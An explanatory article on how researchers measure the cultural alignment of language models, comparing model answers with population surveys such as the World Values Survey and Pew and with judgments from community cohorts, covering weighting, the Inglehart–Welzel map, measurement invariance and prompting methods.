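# Evaluating the cultural alignment of language models with population surveys and community assessment

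## What it means for a language model to reflect a culture's values

Cultural alignment is how closely the values a language model expresses match those of a specified group of people, called the reference population. This group may be a whole country, a religious community or the speakers of a language. The term describes how similar the model's answers are to the group's and does not imply that they should be similar. Researchers measure the match in two main ways. They give a model the questions from a large population survey and compare its answers with people's, or they ask a small group of community members, called a community cohort, to judge what the model writes.

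How well a language model reflects a culture's values matters because people ask language models about marriage, religion and politics. Questions on these subjects don't have correct answers the way arithmetic questions do, and people in different places disagree about them.

### Where a cultural lean comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A multiple-choice question makes these probabilities easy to see. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave models survey questions with lettered options, read off the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescaled the figures so that they summed to one. The result is the model's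 response distribution, and it has the same form as the shares of people who chose each option. (They do not think that models hold opinions. On their view, what a model expresses reflects the people involved in making it.)

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, developers adjust the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 93% of this text was in English for GPT-3, which OpenAI launched in 2020. French was next at 1.8%. English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people. Adding more languages would help only partly, because people without internet access write very little of the text online, and the paper puts access in Africa at about 29% of the population.

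In the second stage, developers tune the model on human raters' judgments of its answers, so it also matters who the raters are. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied a model from the AI company Anthropic whose raters were mostly North Americans working in English. Anthropic had also trained the model on a small set of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

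How much each stage of training contributes to the values a model reflects is unsettled. Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback shifted toward the views of more liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of feedback training and, to their surprise, saw no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. Both results can hold, since the first study compares groups within the United States and the second compares countries.

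### Values, knowledge and customs

In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 89% of adults in Indonesia called gambling morally wrong. A model could report that figure correctly but still tell a user who asks whether gambling is wrong that it is a matter of personal choice. It would then describe Indonesians' values accurately without expressing them. A model could also express those values but not follow Indonesian customs, for example by giving the answer most Indonesians would give in a tone that an Indonesian reader finds rude.

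Tests often fail to distinguish a model's knowledge of a culture's customs from the values it expresses. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed more than 90 papers and found that they used datasets about food, etiquette and moral values as proxies for "culture", which none of the papers explicitly defined. A high score on a quiz about wedding food is weak evidence of how a model will answer a question on whether a daughter may marry against her parents' wishes.

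Studies show that a model can have one skill needed to respond appropriately to a culture but lack another. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) gives the example of a model that opens a reply in Korean with the equivalent of "Good question!", which may be grammatical but is awkward because it follows English habits of conversation. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models could work out a user's country from clues such as a French shop's web address, but did not use it when they answered, for example when choosing a currency or a unit of temperature.

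Values and norms also affect a model's answers differently. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes an experiment that gave three models a country's name, a relevant value, a relevant norm, or some combination of these. The value indicated what mattered in a situation but not what to do about it, and it added little once the model had the norm. When the experimenters supplied a norm that contradicted the real one, all three models did worse than with no information. So a model can follow a stated norm without having, or at least without using, the knowledge needed to recognize that the norm is incorrect.

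### Default answers and directed answers

A model gives a default answer when the prompt names no country or group, and a directed answer when the prompt tells it whom to represent. Telling a model to represent a particular country is called country prompting. Santurkar and colleagues use "representativeness" for how closely a model's default answers match a population's, and "steerability" for how well a model can take on a group's views when instructed.

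A single score should not combine a model's default answers with those it gives when asked to answer as someone from a particular country, because an average can hide how each is wrong. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it put only 0.8% of its probability on "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of both Americans and Russians had chosen, and most of the rest on "depends on the situation". When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%. "Morally acceptable" got only 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians had chosen it, so the answer reduced a divided country to a stereotype.

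Naming a country also changes what the question tests. "How would someone from Russia respond?" tests the model's knowledge of Russians, which can be wrong. Some researchers drop the role-play and ask for a stated distribution, which is the model's estimate of how many people would choose each answer. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), for example, prompts the model to consider adults living in Argentina in 2017 and give a probability for each point on a ten-point scale. A model could estimate these probabilities perfectly even if its default answers resembled nobody's in Argentina.

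Real conversations often fall between these cases. A user who never mentions a country may still reveal it through a place name or a currency. A user who reveals nothing gets the model's default answers. In *The Culture Within*, these answers, given without any cultural information, fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States better than other countries by 21.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

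### Why a country stands in for a culture

Almost every study uses a country or a language in place of a culture. Of the 90 papers that Adilazuarda and colleagues classified, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. In a later count of research on improving the cultural abilities of language software, *CultureMINE* (2026) found that 72.8% of the papers relied mainly on language, 22.2% on geography and 5% on something else.

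Researchers use countries and languages to stand in for cultures mostly for practical reasons. The big surveys publish their results by country, and a translation program can change a prompt's language. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) matched thirteen languages to survey results by assigning each language to one country, such as Urdu to Pakistan, Bengali to Bangladesh and German to Germany. They concede that this disregards minorities and diasporas, but defend it as the closest approximation available. It also leaves out the many millions of Bengali speakers in India.

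*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) draws on the anthropologists Akhil Gupta and James Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that national borders are a poor guide to where one culture stops, because politics, colonization and migration made the nation-state. The paper criticizes one test for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". *CuBEs* (2026) points out that a single national baseline can also hide differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity within a country. Dividing a country into subgroups does not fully solve the problem, because someone has to choose them. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that researchers tend to pick the categories used in Western debates about diversity and to miss others, such as caste.

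Equating culture with country does more harm to some claims than to others. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), a study of ten models, concedes that it is "a gross simplification" but keeps it for a broad overview, which seems fair. A country average can support the claim that a model's answers are closer to those of Dutch respondents than to those of Nigerian ones, but not the claim that the model represents Nigerians, because the average does not show which Nigerians it represents.

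### One question, two kinds of evidence

The World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers have repeated in many countries since 1981, includes an item on divorce. An item is one survey question with its fixed answer options. Interviewers ask people how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The percentage of respondents in a country who choose each number is the national response distribution. To make the results easier to read, analysts at King's College London group 1 to 3 as "not justifiable", 4 to 7 as "maybe justifiable" and 8 to 10 as "justifiable". A researcher can put the same item to a model and compare the model's response distribution with the national one.

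The wording of a survey question affects what the comparison can show. Pew Research Center also asks about divorce, but offers the answers "morally acceptable", "morally unacceptable" and "not a moral issue". In nearly all of its 25 countries, two-thirds or more of adults chose either "morally acceptable" or "not a moral issue". Someone who thinks divorce is not a moral issue can choose that answer in Pew's survey but has to pick a number on the WVS scale.

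Few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10, as a survey might. Suppose a woman writes that her husband has gambled away their savings and asks whether she should leave him. Twenty members of her community could read the model's advice and say whether it is acceptable and why. One might object that it sends her to a lawyer before anyone has spoken to the two families. Another might approve of the advice but find it far too blunt. A rating on a ten-point scale would not record these objections, although the opinions of twenty people cannot show what share of the country agrees with them.

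Adilazuarda and colleagues take from Clifford Geertz and Pierre Bourdieu an old anthropological distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description records from outside what a group of people believe or do, while a thick description adds those people's own account of why. Survey results are thin, and a cohort's explanations are at least a step toward thick description.

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires and judgments of concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A person's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values that person put first in a given situation, and the order of those values could reverse between topics. People also reached similar judgments based on different values. The study covers only four Asian countries, but if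 its findings hold elsewhere, a model could match a nation's answers to a survey question about divorce and still give advice on divorce that people there reject.

### A goal or a description

Researchers disagree about the purpose of matching a culture's values. Yao and colleagues treat a match as a goal, defining cultural value alignment as a model's ability to respond, across many sensitive situations, in line with the distribution of judgments in the target community. The case for this goal is that a model that applies one country's values everywhere may serve other people badly. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite studies in which users felt alienated by systems without cultural awareness, came to mistrust them, and eventually stopped using them.

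Santurkar and colleagues call their test a probe and warn developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately. They argue that a closer match is sometimes undesirable, as when a group holds racist views, and sometimes impossible, since no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Arora and colleagues raise a similar worry about values that harm part of a society. A model could also match a country's mainstream views exactly and still misrepresent a minority's views. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title abbreviates "Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic", notes that the WVS captures the mainstream views in a country but not all of its views.

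Rebecca Johnson, lead author on the GPT-3 study, gives the fullest defense of the descriptive position in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026). She calls her approach "measurement before prescription". She argues that a benchmark should show where a model's answers fall among recorded human answers, and that public deliberation should settle what ought to change. Johnson is a moral value pluralist. She believes that many legitimate values conflict and that no calculation can resolve the conflict, but she does not conclude that all values are equally valid.

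Much of the dispute depends on whether an answer is directed, meaning the prompt names a culture, or default, meaning it does not. When a user asks how Egyptians see divorce, accuracy is an obvious goal. *LLMs and Cultural Values* takes no position on whether answers should vary with the language of the prompt, but it treats a closer match as the objective when the prompt names a culture. The goal for default answers is harder to settle, because any answer will be closer to the views of some populations than others. A survey can show which populations those are, but choosing among them requires a further argument about fairness, harm or what users want.

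### The first survey comparisons, 2022 and 2023

In a study that appeared in March 2022, Johnson and colleagues gave GPT-3 value-laden texts from several countries and checked whether the values changed in its responses. In some cases, the output had shifted toward views dominant in the United States. They later used the World Values Survey (WVS) to interpret the results, but did not measure how closely the output matched the survey.

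Arora and colleagues tested whether three smaller multilingual models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, ranked thirteen countries' values as surveys did, using correlations. These models predict missing words, so the researchers rewrote survey questions as sentences with a gap. For example, they compared each model's scores for "important" and "unimportant" as the missing word in a sentence about time for personal or home life. They used 238 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and 24 from the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions of culture. No correlation with either survey was statistically significant. Thirteen countries are very few for such a test, so the result is stronger evidence against a strong correlation than against a moderate one. The models also did not agree well with each other, even though mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia.

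While interning at Google in 2022, Johnson also built a WVS benchmark and tried it on the company's LaMDA and PaLM models. The benchmark recorded the probability of every answer option, averaged over several wordings of each question. She first published it in her 2026 thesis.

The approach took its now familiar form in 2023. In March, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with the American public and 60 groups within it, using 1,498 questions from Pew's polls. On most topics, the models' default answers agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Telling a model which group to represent improved its match with that group only modestly. In June, Durmus and colleagues applied the method to other countries, using 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The one model they tested gave default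 answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country moved the model's answers toward those of people there, but translating the questions did not have the same effect. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

Durmus and colleagues recorded the model's probability for each answer option and compared the whole distribution with each country's. Johnson is therefore wrong about their study when she writes that the WVS studies after hers treated a model as a single respondent giving one answer per question. All the models in these early studies are now several generations old, but later researchers kept the procedure.

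## The population surveys used for comparison

Most studies that compare a model with a country take their data on the country from a few large surveys. These surveys usually question a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. This lets researchers estimate a nation's answers from those of a thousand or so people and calculate the margin of error.

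### The main surveys

The WVS has the widest coverage. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, by the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the survey has reached over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981. The standard method is an interview in the respondent's home, and according to WVS Indonesia, the survey's Indonesian team, each national sample must represent at least 95% of the population. Practice varies, and the WVS guidelines in the catalog of the IHSN, an international network for household surveys, also have rules for quota sampling. Interviewers using quotas look for set numbers of, say, young women or older men, and no one can calculate a person's chance of selection.

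The European Values Study (EVS) also began in 1981 and shares many questions with the WVS. A joint file of their common questions for 2017 to 2022 holds 102 surveys and more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. That is an average of about 1,500 people per survey. Researchers who want a longer record use the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which merges the two programs' data since 1981 and contains 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories.

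| Survey | Whom it samples | Usual number per country | How often | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey | Adults worldwide | 1,200 or more | About every five years | Religion, family, morality, politics, trust, well-being |
| European Values Study | Adults in Europe | 1,200 or more | Every nine years | Much the same, with more on work and national identity |
| Pew's Global Attitudes surveys | Adults, in about 25 countries in recent rounds | About 1,000 | Yearly since 2002 | Foreign countries and leaders, democracy, the economy, religion |
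| European Social Survey | People aged 15 and over in Europe | About 1,500 | Every two years since 2002 | Politics, trust, immigration, well-being, personal values |
| Regional barometers, such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro | Adults in one part of the world | 1,000 to 2,400 | Usually every one to three years | Democracy, government, living conditions |
| Hofstede's original questionnaire | Employees of IBM | Varied widely | Two rounds between 1967 and 1973 | Work goals, relations with managers |

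Unlike the other data sets, Hofstede's comes from the staff of a single company, IBM. He used about 116,000 questionnaires that the company had collected, and he compared people in similar jobs so that occupational differences would not be mistaken for national ones. This is a reasonable way to compare IBM's German and Japanese engineers, but they are not a sample of Germans or Japanese. The 24 questions that Arora and colleagues put to language models come from a later version of the questionnaire, but many of the published country scores are still based on the IBM data.

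The newest complete round of the WVS is wave 7, which closed in April 2024 with a final update that added Uzbekistan (2022) and India (2023). Wave 8 started in early 2024 in Canada and Thailand. The World Values Survey (2025) planned to cover more than 80 countries between 2024 and 2026, but Alexander expects the wave to finish by the end of 2028. Her estimate is in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the final report of the project that paid for the South African part of wave 8. Interviewers there put more than 200 questions to 4,000 people in seven languages between October and December 2024. In Europe, the first country in the new EVS round began interviewing in December 2025, as the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* reports, and others followed during 2026. For most countries, researchers who compare a model with the WVS today are therefore still using wave 7 or an earlier wave.

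### Weights and missing answers

The people who answer a survey rarely have the same makeup as the country. In New Zealand, where wave 7 was conducted by post, the organizers expected too many older people and too few younger ones to reply, according to their report in the IHSN catalog. Researchers correct for this by giving some respondents more weight than others. In poststratification, they weight each group to match its share of the population. Suppose adults under 35 are 40% of a population but only 25% of the sample. Each of them gets a weight of 40/25, or 1.6, and each older adult gets 60/75, or 0.8. If 60% of the younger adults and 30% of the older ones accept divorce, the estimate for the country is 37.5% without weights and 42% with them.

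Weights can also correct for people's unequal chances of selection. The European Social Survey, in *Weighting*, advises researchers to use weights in every analysis. But weights can't correct for differences between people who reply and people of the same age who don't. If the young New Zealanders who return the form are unusually interested in politics, the weighted figure will overstate the country's interest in politics.

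A separate weight makes each country count equally. The IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) shows a weight of 0.833 for each of the 1,200 respondents in the Philippines, so that the country counts as 1,000 people. Without such a weight, South Africa's 4,000 respondents would affect a pooled average more than three times as much as the 1,200 Filipinos.

Missing answers are harder to deal with because they are not spread evenly. Some respondents refuse a question or say they don't know, and for some questions a country has no valid answers at all. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* found that the gaps in its WVS data were mostly on politically and morally sensitive questions, and mostly in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

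Researchers have handled these gaps in two ways. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's models with the IVS and left out any country that had no valid answers to at least one of their ten questions. This excluded Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all mostly Muslim, so the study's average across countries is less informative about the Muslim world than it seems. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* keeps such countries and scores them on the remaining questions. A question stays in a country's score only if more than half of the respondents answered it in every wave, and nine of the 40 countries lost at least one question. Their scores therefore rest on less evidence and on a slightly different set of questions. Keeping the countries seems better for studying cultural differences, as long as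 researchers use the same reduced set of questions for the model, as the second study did.

### Building the Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the survey results, which cover hundreds of questions and a hundred countries, to a map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and political participation. A country's position depends on ten indicators.

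| Indicator | Answer that moves a country toward the secular-rational or self-expression end |
| --- | --- |
| **Traditional to secular-rational** | |
| Importance of God | Less important |
| Abortion | More justifiable |
| National pride | Less proud |
| Greater respect for authority in future | A bad thing |
| Autonomy index: qualities children should learn | Independence and determination, over religious faith and obedience |
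| **Survival to self-expression** | |
| Happiness | Happier |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted |
| Petitions | Has signed one |
| Homosexuality | More justifiable |
| Post-materialist index: the two most important national goals out of four | Free speech and more say for the people, over order and stable prices |

The researcher first makes sure that a higher number always means more of what an item measures. On the happiness question, 1 means "very happy" and 4 means "not at all happy", so the researcher has to reverse the scale. On the abortion question, 10 already means "always justifiable", so the scale can stay as it is.

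Next, the researcher standardizes each item so that ten-point questions don't outweigh four-point ones. This means subtracting the average answer of all respondents and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around that average. If the average answer on homosexuality were 4 and the standard deviation 3, a person who answered 10 would score (10 − 4)/3, or +2.

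Studies differ in the third step, which combines the items into two numbers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* takes a plain average of the standardized items on each axis. This gives each item equal weight, but the study splits the autonomy index into its four qualities, so it counts child-rearing four times where other studies count it once.

Tao and colleagues follow the WVS's own instructions and use principal component analysis, which derives the weights from the data. The first component is the weighted sum of the ten items that captures as much of the variation between people as a single number can. The second captures as much as possible of what is left. A rotation then turns the two axes until each item bears mainly on one of them. For this analysis they used pairwise deletion, which means that the correlation between two items draws on everyone who answered both, even if they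 skipped others. Finally, they rescaled the scores with fixed formulas from the WVS:

survival to self-expression = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

traditional to secular-rational = 1.61 × second component − 0.01

The last step is to average the scores of each country's respondents, using the survey weights. Tao and colleagues then averaged again over all the years from 2005 to 2022 in which a country took part, so a country that changed a lot in that time appears somewhere between its earlier and later positions. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* gives each country a separate position for each wave. Researchers place a language model on either map by applying the same calculations to its answers.

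The two methods produce maps with different units. Component scores normally have a standard deviation of 1 across respondents, and the first formula increases this to 1.81. An average of five standardized items would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 if the items were unrelated, but they are related, so the actual value is somewhat higher. The average country is 0.40 units from the center of the equal-weight map. A gap of 1 between a model and a country is therefore very large on that map but fairly modest on the component-score map. Distances cannot be converted exactly between the maps because the items are weighted differently. Readers therefore cannot tell which model came closer by comparing a distance of 1.5 on one map with 0.3 on the other.

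Both maps also discard much of the survey data. In the analysis by Tao and colleagues, the two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers to ten questions, which are a small part of the survey. High acceptance of homosexuality can offset low trust, so two countries, or a country and a model, can share a point on the map but differ on both.

### Whether a question means the same thing everywhere

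Putting countries on one map assumes that the questions measure the same thing in each country. Statisticians test this by checking how answers correlate. If accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality all express one underlying value, people who accept one should tend to accept the others, and the pattern should be much the same in Sweden and Pakistan. A set of questions that passes this test has measurement invariance. The weakest form requires only that the same questions group together in every country. A stronger form also requires each question to be tied to the underlying value equally strongly in every country. The strongest form adds that people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in. Strictly, comparing national averages requires this strongest form.

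Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, ran such tests and found little evidence that the map's two dimensions exist as consistent orientations among the public. They also tested Welzel's two newer dimensions, secular values and emancipative values (roughly, how much people want freedom and equality for themselves and others). These did better but were not very comparable outside a few advanced democracies.

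In the same issue of the journal, Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied that this is the wrong test. Their scores describe societies rather than personalities, and items that barely correlate within a country can correlate strongly across national averages. They would judge a score by how well it predicts other facts about countries. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, added that if nearly everyone in a country answers 1 on two ten-point questions, there is almost no variation left to correlate. The two items will look unrelated there even if people understand them as Swedes do, so a failed test need not mean a difference in understanding.

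Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) disagree with the critique in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. They argue that it ignores statistical methods designed for ordered answer options. They also argue that the proposed alternative is circular, because a correlation between national scores and, for example, democracy is only informative if the scores are already comparable.

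Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, had already reached a conclusion between these positions. He pointed out that Alemán and Woods had tested only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, with only one country representing each of three zones. He tested all ten, and the twelve-item index of emancipative values still failed even the weakest requirement. But when he used a method that tolerates small differences, the part of the index made up of questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce passed the stronger tests across all WVS countries.

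Sokolov's result is probably the most useful of these for work on language models. It suggests that researchers can compare countries on sexual and reproductive choice with some confidence, and two of the three questions on that topic are used in the map. He did not test the map itself, but his results give little reason to trust small differences in position that depend on the other eight indicators. Welzel and Inglehart's defense is also hard to apply to language models. A national score may be useful because it predicts how democratic a country is, but a language model has no elections or courts that its score could predict.

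The dispute matters less for a study that compares a model with one country on one question at a time, because the questions don't need to form a scale. The translated question still has to mean the same thing as the original, and researchers need to be careful if they claim that the model is closer to one country than to another.

### What a scale is really measuring

The questions in a survey scale can be consistent with one another and still measure something other than what the scale's name suggests. Thomas Talhelm, a cultural psychologist, thinks this happened with collectivism, the tendency to put group obligations ahead of personal wishes. In *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (2026), Talhelm, Wei and colleagues describe a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference between East Asians and Westerners, although historians and anthropologists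 of East Asia had expected East Asians to score higher. Dolan (2026), in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, mentions an analysis in which Japan scored as less collectivistic than the United States.

Psychologists had two explanations based on how people answer surveys. People in some cultures agree more readily with any statement. People also compare themselves with those around them, so an American may report being collectivistic because she is more collectivistic than her neighbors. Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both explanations, but think the main problem is the concept of collectivism. The older scales mixed warm feelings toward people in general with binding duties to particular people. The item "To me, pleasure is spending time with others" expresses a warm feeling, and plenty of Americans would agree with it. A statement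 that families should care for aging parents at home expresses a duty.

Talhelm's team wrote a new scale of what they call responsibilism, which asks only about duties in close relationships, and gave it to 12,247 people in 100 countries. *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, the study's press release on ResponseSource, reports that Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia, while North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. It also reports that the scores overlapped little with eight of the most-cited collectivism scales and predicted behavior better than those scales did, including how many people live alone and whether people give blood for relatives or for strangers.

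The link to behavior makes the argument convincing, because a scale that only produced the expected ranking could have been built to do so. The sample is small for any single country, averaging about 120 people, a tenth of what the WVS requires. The criticism is aimed at psychologists' collectivism scales. The Inglehart–Welzel map does not share this particular fault, because none of its ten indicators measures enjoyment of other people's company.

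*Individualism–Collectivism*, which builds a new index for 102 countries and territories from WVS and EVS data, finds that Hofstede substantially overestimated individualism in English-speaking countries and collectivism in East Asia. His scores therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West that the older questionnaires Talhelm criticizes missed. A researcher testing whether a model is too individualistic for Japan could get opposite answers depending on which measure she uses.

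### Differences within countries, and old fieldwork

A national sample is large enough to describe a country as a whole but often too small to describe the groups within it. With 1,200 respondents drawn at random, a percentage near 50 has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. A minority that makes up 5% of the population would supply about 60 of those respondents, and the margin for that group alone would be about 13 points. Margins in real surveys are larger because interviewers visit clusters of households, and neighbors tend to resemble each other. Alexander attributes South Africa's sample of 4,000, roughly triple the usual size, to the country's cultural and demographic diversity. Even in a sample that large, a 5% minority would have about 200 respondents and a margin of about 7 points.

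Some people have no chance of being selected. The rules that WVS Indonesia describes sometimes let a national team leave out a region with less than 1 to 3% of the population for practical reasons. Leaving out a remote island or a border district hardly affects the average of a large country, but most of the speakers of a language may live there. The national figures are then no help in studying how well a model serves those speakers.

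The other weakness of the survey data is its age. Wave 7 interviews began in 2017, so a model released in late 2026 may be compared with answers that are nine years old, or older if the researchers average over several waves. This probably makes little difference on questions where opinion changes slowly, such as the importance of God in a very religious country, but where opinion changes quickly, a model could match people's present views and be marked wrong. Until the rest of wave 8 is available, the simplest safeguard is to give the year of the interviews next to each country's figure, since "wave 7" can mean 2017 in one country and 2023 in another.

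## Putting survey questions to a language model

A survey records one answer from each of a thousand or more people, and the spread of those answers shows how divided a country is. A researcher testing a language model has only one model to ask, so she has to decide what counts as its answer and whose answer the prompt should ask for. Either decision can change the result more than switching models would.

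### Five ways of getting an answer

The WVS asks people how important religion is in their lives and offers four answers. In a hypothetical country, 40% of people choose "very important", 30% "rather important", 20% "not very important" and 10% "not at all important". The table gives invented examples of the replies a researcher might get by asking a model this question in five ways. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service, without access to its inner workings.

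| Method | What comes back | What it measures | Works on closed models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forced choice | "Very important" | A likely answer to one wording of the question | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | 90 replies of "very important" and 10 of "rather important" | How consistently the model gives an answer | Yes |
| Option probabilities | 91%, 8%, 1%, 0% | How probable each option is as the model's next words | Only if the developer releases them |
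| Stated distribution | "40%, 30%, 20%, 10%" | The model's estimate of how people answer | Yes |
| Coded free text | A paragraph on faith, which a coder marks "rather important" | The position in the model's text, as the coder reads it | Yes |

Forced choice takes the least compute of these methods and is the least informative. "Very important" is the most common answer in this country, but 60% of people there gave a different one, and the reply doesn't show whether the model has any information about them.

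A hundred replies from a model can't stand in for a hundred respondents, because how much the replies vary depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the replies nearly identical, even though opinion in the country hasn't changed. A model could also contain the accurate figure that 40% of a country's people find religion very important and still produce "very important" every time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* avoids repeated sampling partly for this reason.

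In practice, a model's replies to the same question vary little. For *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Ayla Rigouts Terryn and Bram Bulté asked ten models each question twelve times, ten times at a temperature of 1 and twice at zero. On average, 87% of the replies matched the most common one.

Reading the option probabilities from one run gives roughly the same result as collecting a very large number of replies, so it has the same flaw. Many developers also don't release them, and the first-token probabilities can favor a different answer from the one the model writes. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté cite studies in which these two answers differed more than half the time for some models.

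Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated the problem with a biased coin. Their prompt gave the chance of heads and asked for a flip. The probability the model assigned to "heads" was far from the stated chance, which a proper simulation would have matched. The results were much closer when the model wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the odds.

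They then tried the same methods on surveys, using five models and questions about American opinion, international opinion and taste in books. The prompts named the group to represent, and some also included the group's answers to five similar questions. Measured by its option probabilities, GPT-4 put 55% of its probability on the wrong answers. That fell to 28% when it wrote thirty answers in a row and to 23% when it stated the distribution. Guessing that all the options were equally popular would have misplaced 36%, so using option probabilities, the standard method, made GPT-4 look worse than a model with no information.

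This is good evidence for asking a model to state a distribution when the aim is to test what it can report about a population. It is weaker evidence that models understand people. On the American questions, GPT-4's estimates were only a little better than those of crowd workers (20% misplaced against 25%), and Meister and colleagues note that people are poor at guessing the opinions of the other political party. The models were also poor at writing answers that matched their estimates. Anthropic's Opus did 44% worse when it wrote thirty answers than when it stated the distribution.

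A stated distribution cannot show a model's default answer, because it is always an estimate of some group's answers. Even when *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* left out the country, its prompt still had to refer to "a population of adults". The study used stated distributions with four models from 2026 and averaged ten distributions for each question, because a model's figures vary from one response to the next.

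Free text is the closest of the five to ordinary use, but a person or a program has to score it numerically. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), which adapted the GLOBE survey of cultural values, used a jury of language models for this, so the result depends on the jury as well as on the model under test.

Some items don't quite fit any of these methods. The WVS asks people to choose up to five qualities that children should learn, so someone who chooses obedience can choose only four others. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* therefore showed models the whole list and asked how likely people were to choose each quality. Johnson also presented the whole list, but counted the five qualities with the highest probabilities as the model's choices.

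### Whose answer the prompt requests

The religion item asks about "your life", which a model doesn't have. Without further instructions, models switch between answering as a person and as software. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure. Both answers are valid on the scale, but the second gives no information about human values. The researchers left prompts without further instructions out of their analysis of values and used "reply from the perspective of a human" as their neutral version.

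Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four framings. One gave no country. The other three added a sentence before the question:

- the user's country: "I am from Jordan."
- role-play: "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- a forecast: "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

The researchers used 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and 13 settings, each combining a language and a country, such as Arabic in Egypt or French in Canada. Four models gave 21,008 responses, one for every combination of model, question, setting and framing. The baseline was each model's answer in English with no country named. The researchers measured how much closer each framing brought the answer to those of the people surveyed, on a scale with a maximum of 1 and negative values for answers that moved further away.

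| Model | No country, local language | User's country | Role-play | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting matched people's answers best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it beat role-play in all 13 settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with either method. Forecasting changed Claude's answers by 0.209 on average but brought them only 0.019 closer to people's, so the size of the change alone is a poor measure of success.

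Even with the best framing, GPT-5.4's forecasts closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable because the study compared a single answer with those of a whole population, and one answer can't match them all when people in a country disagree.

The improvement was greatest where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. Three of the four models made their best forecasts for Jordan, and religion was the easiest subject for all four. Forecasts for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little, and Qwen's became worse. Trust in institutions was hard to forecast everywhere. For example, GPT-5.4 did not predict the unusually high trust that people in China report.

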